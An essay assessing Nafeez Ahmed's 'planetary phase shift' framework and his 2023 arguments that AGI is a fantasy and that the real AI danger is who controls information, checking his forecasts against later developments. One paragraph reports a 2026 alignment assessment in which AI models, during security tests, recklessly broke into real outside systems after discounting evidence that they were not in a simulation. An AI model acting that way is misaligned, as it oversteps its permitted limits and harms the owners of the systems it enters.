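Ahmed combined RethinkX's ideas about technology with his own work on collapse in *“Planetary phase shift” as a new systems framework* (2024), a peer-reviewed paper in the journal *Foresight*. In the draft he submitted, he called the theory the "global phase shift". He says in *The Planetary Phase Shift* that he revised the paper several times in response to the reviewers' comments.

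The theory starts from the adaptive cycle, a model by the Canadian ecologist C. S. Holling in which systems pass through growth, conservation, release and reorganisation. Holling suggested in 2004 that the whole world might be entering the last two stages. Ahmed was already using the idea in an August 2022 interview with Aviva Investors. The dates below come from extracts of the paper in P2P Foundation's *Five Foundational Sectors of Civilization*.

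| Stage | In a forest | In industrial civilization, according to Ahmed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | New trees spread over cleared ground | From about the 15th century: colonial conquest, printing, then coal and factories |
| Conservation | The forest becomes dense and efficient but rigid | From 1945 to the 1970s: the system settles around oil, mass production and liberal democracy |
| Release | A fire or other shock breaks it down and frees nutrients | From 2000 to 2020: financial, energy, food and environmental crises overlap |
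| Reorganisation | New combinations of species take hold | Beginning now: new technologies and institutions compete to replace the old |

Ahmed adds the idea of a phase transition, a sudden change in how a system is organised, such as water turning to steam. He argues that when all the main parts of a civilization go through such changes at once, the whole changes too.

Ahmed takes his list of a society's parts from *Rethinking Humanity*, a 2020 book by Arbib and Seba. The book says every society has a production system with five sectors: energy, transport, food, information and materials. It also has an organising system, which covers its politics, economy, culture and values. The production system determines what a society could do, and the organising system determines who owns the new tools and who benefits from them. In *The End of Scarcity?*, Ahmed compares the two systems to hardware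 and software.

Electricity is his clearest example. He cites research suggesting that the cheapest clean grid would have about three times as much solar and wind capacity as demand requires. Such a grid could produce enough on dull days to need up to 90% less battery storage, and on bright days it would have a huge surplus at almost no extra cost. Households and towns could share that surplus, or use it for desalination and recycling. But a company that profits from scarce electricity has little reason to build so much capacity, and might switch off the surplus to protect its prices. This is a good argument for changing market rules along with the technology, but a much weaker one for changing a whole civilization's worldview, which Ahmed also thinks is necessary.

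He thinks the industrial order will end no matter what people do, and that one of two outcomes will follow. If the organising system adapts, a new life-cycle begins, with abundant energy and food and less damage to nature. If it doesn't, environmental stress and political breakdown feed each other, as in his 2017 model, and civilization collapses. The International Environment Forum's *Transforming Civilisation* (2025), a summary of one of his articles, also mentions a "new dark age" as a failure less severe than collapse.

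Ahmed's main criticism of Arbib and Seba draws on his doctoral work. They attribute the rise of industrial Europe largely to the printing press. He objects that they leave out empire and slavery, which supplied much of the wealth for industrialization, and the scientific knowledge that Europeans took from the Islamic world. His criticism improves on their account but also makes the theory harder to use for prediction. If conquest and borrowed ideas mattered as much as cheap books, a forecaster can't predict the next civilization from cost curves alone.

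### What would count against it

The paper contains little new data. Ahmed gathers published studies of energy, climate, food, recessions and political polarisation and assigns them to stages of the cycle. He names five production sectors but examines four, leaving materials without a section of its own. He also cites researchers who have applied the adaptive cycle to the Maya and to prehistoric Europe. Those cases show that the model fits societies that rose and fell, as almost any model with a rise and a fall would, but not that someone living in one could have used it to predict what would come next.

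The boundaries between stages are also loose. In the paper, growth begins around the 15th century, whereas Holling, as Ahmed reports him, dated it from the Second World War. The published version puts the move into conservation between 1945 and the 1970s, but the draft version, *‘Global Phase Shift’ as a New Systems Framework for Collective Intelligence*, placed the system's peak between the 1970s and 2000. Ahmed says the stages shouldn't be used rigidly. That is sensible for a historian, but a forecaster needs a measurement that shows when a stage has ended, and Ahmed doesn't provide one.

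This makes the theory difficult to test. Ahmed counts crises as signs of release and inventions as signs of reorganisation, and the world has always had plenty of both. The theory would also fit either outcome, collapse or renewal. He writes that researchers can adjust the framework and rethink its theory as new data come in. Theories should be revised in response to evidence, but a theory that can be made to fit every result doesn't predict much.

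Some of its claims are easier to check. Ahmed cites a projection that by 2030 the oil industry will use about 25% of the energy it produces to keep producing, and by 2050 about 50%. Those shares correspond to an EROI of 4 and then 2. If the ratio stays well above those levels, that will count against his account of why fossil fuels must decline. He also says that recessions are getting longer and larger, because a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from shocks. The American recession of 2020 was very deep but lasted two months, the shortest on record. The most direct test of the whole theory will take longer, because he expects a new production system by around mid-century. He would be wrong if the world of the 2050s still ran mainly on fossil fuels under institutions much like today's.

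### Energy and material limits

The energy scholar Vaclav Smil has long argued that energy transitions are slow. Coal took about sixty years to grow from 5% to 50% of the world's energy supply, and oil never reached 50%. New fuels have also tended to add to old ones rather than replace them. The world burned more coal in 2024 than in any earlier year, more than a century after oil began to compete with it. These patterns are a serious problem for the X-shaped curve, which describes changes in cameras much better than changes in fuels.

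RethinkX answers that conventional forecasters keep underestimating new technologies because they assume steady, linear change. It has a strong case on solar power, which grew from about 1% of the world's electricity in 2015 to about 7% in 2024. That growth gives a *k* of about 0.22 in the S-curve formula, and if *k* stayed constant, solar would supply half of the world's electricity around 2036. This is only a projection, and electricity is only part of energy use, but the growth is much faster than in Smil's examples. A study led by the University of Exeter, which Ahmed cites, projects that solar will dominate electricity by about 2050 on cost alone.

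Seba has overestimated even the growth of solar. In the draft, Ahmed acknowledges that Seba expected 20 million American solar installations by 2022, when there were 3.6 million, and that his forecast for driverless cars was also too early. Ahmed blames social and political barriers for the solar shortfall. He still calls many of the forecasts "startlingly accurate", but his assessment is not independent, because he had worked for the think tank that made them.

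Other critics doubt that there is enough metal. Simon Michaux, then at the Geological Survey of Finland, calculated in 2021 that known reserves of several metals were too small to build a replacement for the fossil fuel system. Much of the metal in his estimate was for batteries, because he assumed that grids would need four weeks of backup storage. Ahmed's plan to build extra solar and wind capacity is a good answer to that assumption, because it replaces most of the batteries. But it also requires far more panels, turbines and power lines, which use up some of the metal saved.

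Ahmed goes too far in the other direction when he writes that the new system would need 300 times less material by weight than the fossil one. The world extracts around 15 billion tonnes of coal, oil and gas a year, and a three-hundredth of that is 50 million tonnes. That is plausible for the refined minerals in clean energy equipment, but not for a total that includes steel, concrete and the rock miners dig up to reach the ore. Clean energy may well need less mining overall, but not 300 times less.

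Reliability is also in dispute. In 2017 Christopher Clack and twenty co-authors criticised a prominent plan to run the United States entirely on wind, water and sunlight, arguing that its modelling was flawed and its assumptions implausible. Ahmed replies that such critics overlook ways to fill gaps in supply, such as trading power across borders and using surplus electricity to make hydrogen or ammonia. These methods can work in principle, but their cost is much less certain, and international grids need the kind of political cooperation that, according to his theory, is breaking down.

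The evidence on EROI has moved in Ahmed's favour. Paul Brockway and colleagues estimated in *Nature Energy* in 2019 that fossil fuels return about 6 to 1 when measured by the energy that reaches users, and about 3 to 1 for fossil-fuelled electricity. Wind and solar compare well by that measure. The comparison also weakens Ahmed's older claim that falling energy returns already threaten industrial society, since modern economies have evidently been running on lower returns than those measured at the wellhead.

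### Age of Transformation

Ahmed now publishes most of this work on his own platform, Age of Transformation, which was running by 2023. He introduced it in *The world's only newsletter on the 'planetary phase-shift'* as a way to help people understand the transition and make better choices, and promised an issue at least once a month. The platform has its own website and appears in the directory of Ghost, a publishing service that competes with Substack, although people often call it a Substack. Ghost's listing, *Be first to the future*, names other contributors, including Ugo Bardi, an Italian scholar who writes about resource depletion and collapse.

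The platform has since become more commercial. In *Age of Transformation Evolves*, Ahmed and Divyesh Desai announced that they were leading the platform together and would pay more attention to where investors put their money. Desai has worked in oil, gas and liquefied natural gas as well as low-carbon fuels. The current description on Age of Transformation calls him a co-founder, although Ahmed had already been running the publication for years when Desai joined. It lists "Investors & Capital Allocators" first among its intended readers and "Citizens & Movement Builders" last. The weekly newsletter is free, and paying subscribers get reports on risks and lists of companies to watch.

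Desai could be useful to Ahmed, who has often predicted the direction of change correctly but been wrong about the timing, which matters a great deal to investors. But the site promises them an edge "months or years before Wall Street", and its account of Ahmed's record lists only successes, such as anticipating the 2008 financial crisis. Investors would also want to know about his failed forecasts for North American oil.

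## How he came to write about AI, and what he argued

Information is one of the five production sectors in Ahmed's theory, so the theory had a place for AI before he wrote about it. His 2015 series on Google had already dealt with who controls information. An older article, which Age of Transformation still lists, cites American defence and NATO documents to argue that autonomous weapons will choose targets, including civilians, using tweets, blogs and Instagram.

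He turned to AI itself in 2023. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023, and prominent researchers and investors were warning that AI might wipe out humanity. Ahmed responded with two essays on his own platform. The first mentions an appeal by health experts that appeared in May 2023, so he published it that month or later. The second refers back to the first and applies the forecasting method he knew from RethinkX.

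### The limits of scaling

Ahmed argued in *AI doomers are wrong. The 'existential threat' is about who controls information* that there was little reason to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His main target was the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who projects the steady doubling of computing power forward to a "singularity", when machines surpass people and transform human life. (Ahmed says Kurzweil expects AGI around 2045. That is Kurzweil's date for the singularity, and he has long predicted human-level AI by 2029.)

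Ahmed objected that no technology improves exponentially forever. The objection is awkward for him because he uses similar curves to forecast solar power and milk. He replied that each technology has to be judged separately. That is fair, but his case therefore depends on the evidence that AI was near its limit.

That evidence was thin. Ahmed cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told an audience at MIT in April 2023 that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would "make them better in other ways". He also cited OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 as showing diminishing returns, and noted that the company had already spent over $100 million. He concluded that this was why OpenAI was not working on a fifth generation.

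The GPT-4 paper does imply diminishing returns, but mild ones. OpenAI fitted the model's prediction error, L, with the formula L = aC^b + c, where C is the computing used in training, b is a negative number, and c is the error that no amount of computing removes. Every tenfold increase in C shrinks the rest of the error, aC^b, by the same proportion. Each improvement costs more than the last, but a company that can raise more money can keep improving its models. A small drop in prediction error can also make a large difference to what a model can do.

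Altman did say that spring that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but Ahmed was wrong about the reason. In November 2023 Altman told the *Financial Times* that work on it had begun, and OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. The strongest public models in December 2026 are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4.

Altman's remark about "other ways" has proved more accurate than Ahmed's reading of it. From 2024 companies made large gains by training models to reason through problems at length and rewarding answers that a computer could check. Ahmed was right that making text predictors bigger would not be enough on its own, but he expected these other routes to fall well short of human ability. Others kept predicting a dead end for years. As late as December 2025 the economist Servaas Storm wrote in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* that the industry's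 strategy "must fail".

### Larson and the art of guessing

Ahmed took his deeper argument from *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by Erik Larson, a machine learning engineer. Larson distinguishes between deductive, inductive and abductive inference. For example, someone who knows that a car needs a charged battery can deduce that a car with a flat one won't start. Someone who has seen a hundred cars fail on cold mornings can infer by induction that cold weather causes trouble. Abductive inference means guessing the explanation that would best account for what is observed, as a mechanic does when a car won't start and any of many faults could be responsible. The mechanic then checks the guess.

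Larson argues that machine learning is induction on a huge scale. A model finds patterns in its data and extends them, so it can't do what Newton did with gravity and come up with an explanation that goes beyond the data. Nobody has a good theory of how people do this, and Larson thinks AI can't approach human intelligence until someone has one. Ahmed agreed, and wrote that models of this kind could not by themselves generate "fundamentally new knowledge".

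This argument had a weakness that was visible in 2023, since engineers often build things before anyone can explain them. Steam engines, for example, came long before the science of heat. Training a model by induction also doesn't limit it to induction. For example, a model can better predict the last page of a detective story if it can work out who did it. Newer training methods come even closer to Ahmed's own description of abduction, in which people propose hypotheses and quickly discard the ones that fail. With these methods, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.

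Mathematics now provides strong evidence against the claim about new knowledge. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof and a computer-checked version in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

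Anthropic followed on 2 December with a five-page paper signed by its model Claude. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras described the paper in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are well-behaved rules for moving the points of a space around. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every such operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space must map some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the single point zero. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. Nobody had such an example before, so the model can't have copied it from its training data.

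Larson could answer that mathematics is a special case, because a proof is either valid or not, while a scientist or a detective has to choose between explanations that no computer can check. That distinction is reasonable, but by making it he would give up much of his original claim. He said that understanding ordinary language requires abduction, and models now do it well. They also find faults in software, which is much like the mechanic's job.

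These results are not evidence for or against sentience. Ahmed cited the philosopher David Chalmers, who argues that even a full account of what the brain does might not explain why we have experiences. Ahmed treated this as a reason to doubt that computers could match human intelligence, but a machine might prove theorems without feeling anything. His simpler point, that a fluent conversation doesn't prove an inner life, is still correct.

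### Chollet and collective intelligence

The essay's other main argument comes from François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, who argued in 2017 that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in language, tools and institutions. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop normal human abilities, whatever their brains' potential. Chollet concluded that improving one machine's "brain" would not set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement, any more than a faster conveyor belt alone raises a factory's output. In his view, civilization as a whole improves itself, and has done so for a long time.

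Ahmed went much further than Chollet, concluding that the idea of general intelligence was "deeply flawed" and AGI a "fantasy". In 2019 Chollet had published a definition of general intelligence for machines and a test of it called ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a new rule from a few examples. GPT-4-era models did very badly on it. When OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024, Chollet called the result a surprising and important advance and told people to update their intuitions. The next month he announced a company, Ndea, to build AGI.

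So Chollet revised his view of what the models could do, and he does not think AGI is a fantasy. His narrower claim about runaway improvement is still open. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Part of the feedback loop therefore exists, but it hasn't produced the sudden takeoff he argued against.

The idea that intelligence is collective has held up well, but it supports Ahmed's argument less than he thought. If much of human intelligence is stored in what people have written, a machine trained on that writing can acquire a good deal of it. The idea does suggest that AI depends on a healthy society. The Ideas Letter's *The Social Edge of Intelligence* discusses "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output lose rare and dissenting views first. It also cites the researcher Andrew Peterson, who found in a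 simulation that cheap AI-generated information could leave public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth.

### Who controls information

After dismissing superintelligence, Ahmed argued that the real existential danger was the abuse of AI by powerful people and institutions. He quoted Chollet's warning about the "highly scalable manipulation of human behaviour" by corporations and governments. A society facing climate, energy and economic crises at once needs reliable information to respond. In Ahmed's 2017 model, poor information keeps the cycle of breakdown going, and the abuse of AI could make it far worse.

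Other writers made a similar case at the time. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, went further in Noema's *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025). Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes a passage in which he calls superintelligence "a quasi-political forecast" and notes that the people predicting it most loudly are building the systems they warn about. This is a good reason to examine their claims, but a forecast that serves someone's interests can still be correct.

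Power over AI has become concentrated. New Left Review's *After AI* reports that nine of the world's ten largest companies are tied to AI's future value, and that eight of those are American. A dispute in early 2026 also showed how much governments want that power. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's models for "all lawful purposes". The government threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, then made a deal with OpenAI for classified missions, so Anthropic's refusal did little to limit what the state could do.

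Ahmed was wrong to present abuse by people as the alternative to loss of control. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but did not find that they tried to conceal anything. Nobody had ordered these break-ins, and the models did not need to be sentient or superintelligent to carry them out. The incidents fall far short of a threat to humanity, but Ahmed's argument leaves out this kind of failure.

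### Five information disruptions

In the second, more ambitious essay, *AI and the Global Phase-Shift*, Ahmed called information one of the "prime motors of history" and AI its fifth great disruption.

| Disruption | Date | Effect, according to Ahmed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Around 3500 BCE | Sumerians preserved knowledge and sustained cities of tens of thousands |
| Printing | 1400s | Church and state lost control of ideas, which opened the way to the Reformation and modern science |
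| Digital computing | From 1945 | Computing power grew exponentially as mass education spread |
| The internet | Late 20th century | Almost anyone could publish, but a few large platforms came to dominate |
| AI | Now | Specialists' abilities become cheap and widely available |

Ahmed argues that the gaps between disruptions are getting shorter. The gaps on this list do shorten, but the list leaves out the telegraph, radio and television, which would break up the five centuries between printing and computing. The link between computers and schooling is also weak. Ahmed notes that the number of primary pupils rose by 500 million between 1945 and 1975. Hardly any of their schools had a computer, and population growth and the new school systems of former colonies explain the rise much better.

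Ahmed's idea of an "information bottleneck" comes from a Santa Fe Institute study of more than 400 past societies over 10,000 years. Societies tended to grow until they reached a certain size, and then needed better ways to handle information, such as writing or money, before they could grow much further. Ahmed believes the whole world is now approaching a similar threshold. However, the early societies couldn't store and process enough information, whereas he thinks the modern world has too much and can't make sense of it. He may well be right about the modern world, but evidence about the first problem doesn't show that failure to solve the second will bring collapse.

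### Costs, cars and jobs

To forecast the spread of AI, Ahmed applied Seba's method to figures from ARK Invest, an American investment manager. ARK reported that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, fell from $4.6 million that year to $450,000 in 2022. It expected the cost to keep falling by 70% a year and reach $30 by 2030.

| Year | Projected cost of training a GPT-3-level model |
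|---|---|
| 2022 | $450,000 |
| 2024 | $40,500 |
| 2026 | $3,645 |
| 2028 | $328 |
| 2030 | $30 |

The arithmetic is correct, since 450,000 × 0.3^8 is about 29.5, but the result is very sensitive to the rate. The fall from 2020 to 2022 was closer to 69% a year, which would give about $41. Ahmed also reported ARK's forecasts that hardware costs would fall by 57% a year and software costs by 47%. If those savings multiply, the price falls by 77% a year, to about $3 in 2030.

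More importantly, the projection applies only to a model that was already out of date when Ahmed wrote. The cost of building the best models was rising, from $4.6 million for GPT-3 to more than $100 million for GPT-4. Falling costs make older capabilities widely available, but only a few companies can afford to build the leading models.

The projection also fits badly with the first essay, in which Ahmed said the technology behind chatbots was "already peaking". In the second, he expected its capabilities to improve exponentially until 2030. He could say he meant improvement within narrow limits, but the second forecast was much closer to what happened. If anything, he was too cautious about adoption, which he expected to become widespread over 10 to 15 years. About three years later, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

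His forecast for driverless cars started with a 2019 estimate by Edwin Olson, an autonomous vehicle entrepreneur, that their performance was doubling every 16 months. At that rate, they would reach full autonomy around 2035, after 12 doublings. Ahmed thought advances in AI would bring that forward to the early 2030s. The American company Waymo now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

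On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Ahmed's date still looks reasonable for cars that can drive almost anywhere, though a limited service has arrived well before it. His prediction about food has held up less well. He thought AI could bring on the disruption of animal farming "far earlier" than RethinkX had forecast.

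He expected driverless cars to lead to wider automation, because the skills needed to navigate a street are also useful in a warehouse or on a building site. He therefore predicted that manual jobs would be disrupted from the late 2030s. He was unsure about cognitive work, and cited an early study of generative AI at a company, which found that novices gained most and experts very little.

AI has changed office work first. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Business Standard reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) that undergraduate enrolment in American computing programmes fell by more than 12% that autumn. Enrolment is only indirect evidence about employment, and students may be reacting to the news as much as to the job market. Still, the novices who gained most in the early study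 are those whose entry-level jobs now look least secure. Ahmed's forecast for manual work can't be judged for another decade.

### Underclass or abundance

Ahmed thought cheap automated labour would remove one of the main limits on what an economy can produce, with two possible results. If today's companies and governments kept control, he thought, they would take most of the gains and create "a vast new global underclass", and the resulting conflict could end in collapse. He dismissed a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a "band aid" that would leave this inequality in place. In the better outcome, households and communities would own the means of producing energy, food and information, and people would be free to spend their time on science, art and leisure.

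His hope for the better outcome depends partly on the claim that the new technologies work best as distributed networks. This is plausible for solar power, since a family can put panels on its roof, but much less plausible for AI, because no family can own a data centre. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the freely downloadable models, the best of which are Chinese and some months behind the leaders, so a few owners don't entirely control the technology. But this falls far short of shared ownership. Ahmed also doesn't explain why a basic income couldn't be a step towards it.

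### What he has written since

Ahmed has not revisited the 2023 claims on his platform, Age of Transformation. Its AI page listed only the two original essays in February 2026, and its archive up to mid-May 2026 has only one title about AI after those essays, that of a bulletin from around the start of August 2025.

In that bulletin, *When Systems Crack*, Ahmed saw China's new Global AI Governance Action Plan as an attempt to write "the rules of the next world-system". He also took Google's and Microsoft's decision to sign the European Union's voluntary code for AI companies as evidence that European rules would shape AI elsewhere. He was right that Europe would matter. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access,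 and fine providers 3%* (2026). But the bulletin is careless in places. It attributes a 2025 decision on offshore wind to the "Biden administration", months after Donald Trump took office.

Ahmed also took Microsoft's $4 trillion valuation as a sign that money was moving into "intangible" businesses that use fewer materials. AI is a poor example of this. New Left Review points out that training and running the models requires an enormous build-up of data centres, cooling systems and grid connections, and that this investment was the main driver of American growth in 2025.

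He has continued to express concern about concentrated power in his political writing. In the summary of one article on Age of Transformation, he accused Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, of "launching an authoritarian coup" within Trump's second presidency. The platform's current description lists AI and robotics as already "disrupting knowledge creation, communication and labour". This claim is firmer than his 2023 view of cognitive work, but he hasn't explained the change or said whether he still considers AGI a fantasy.
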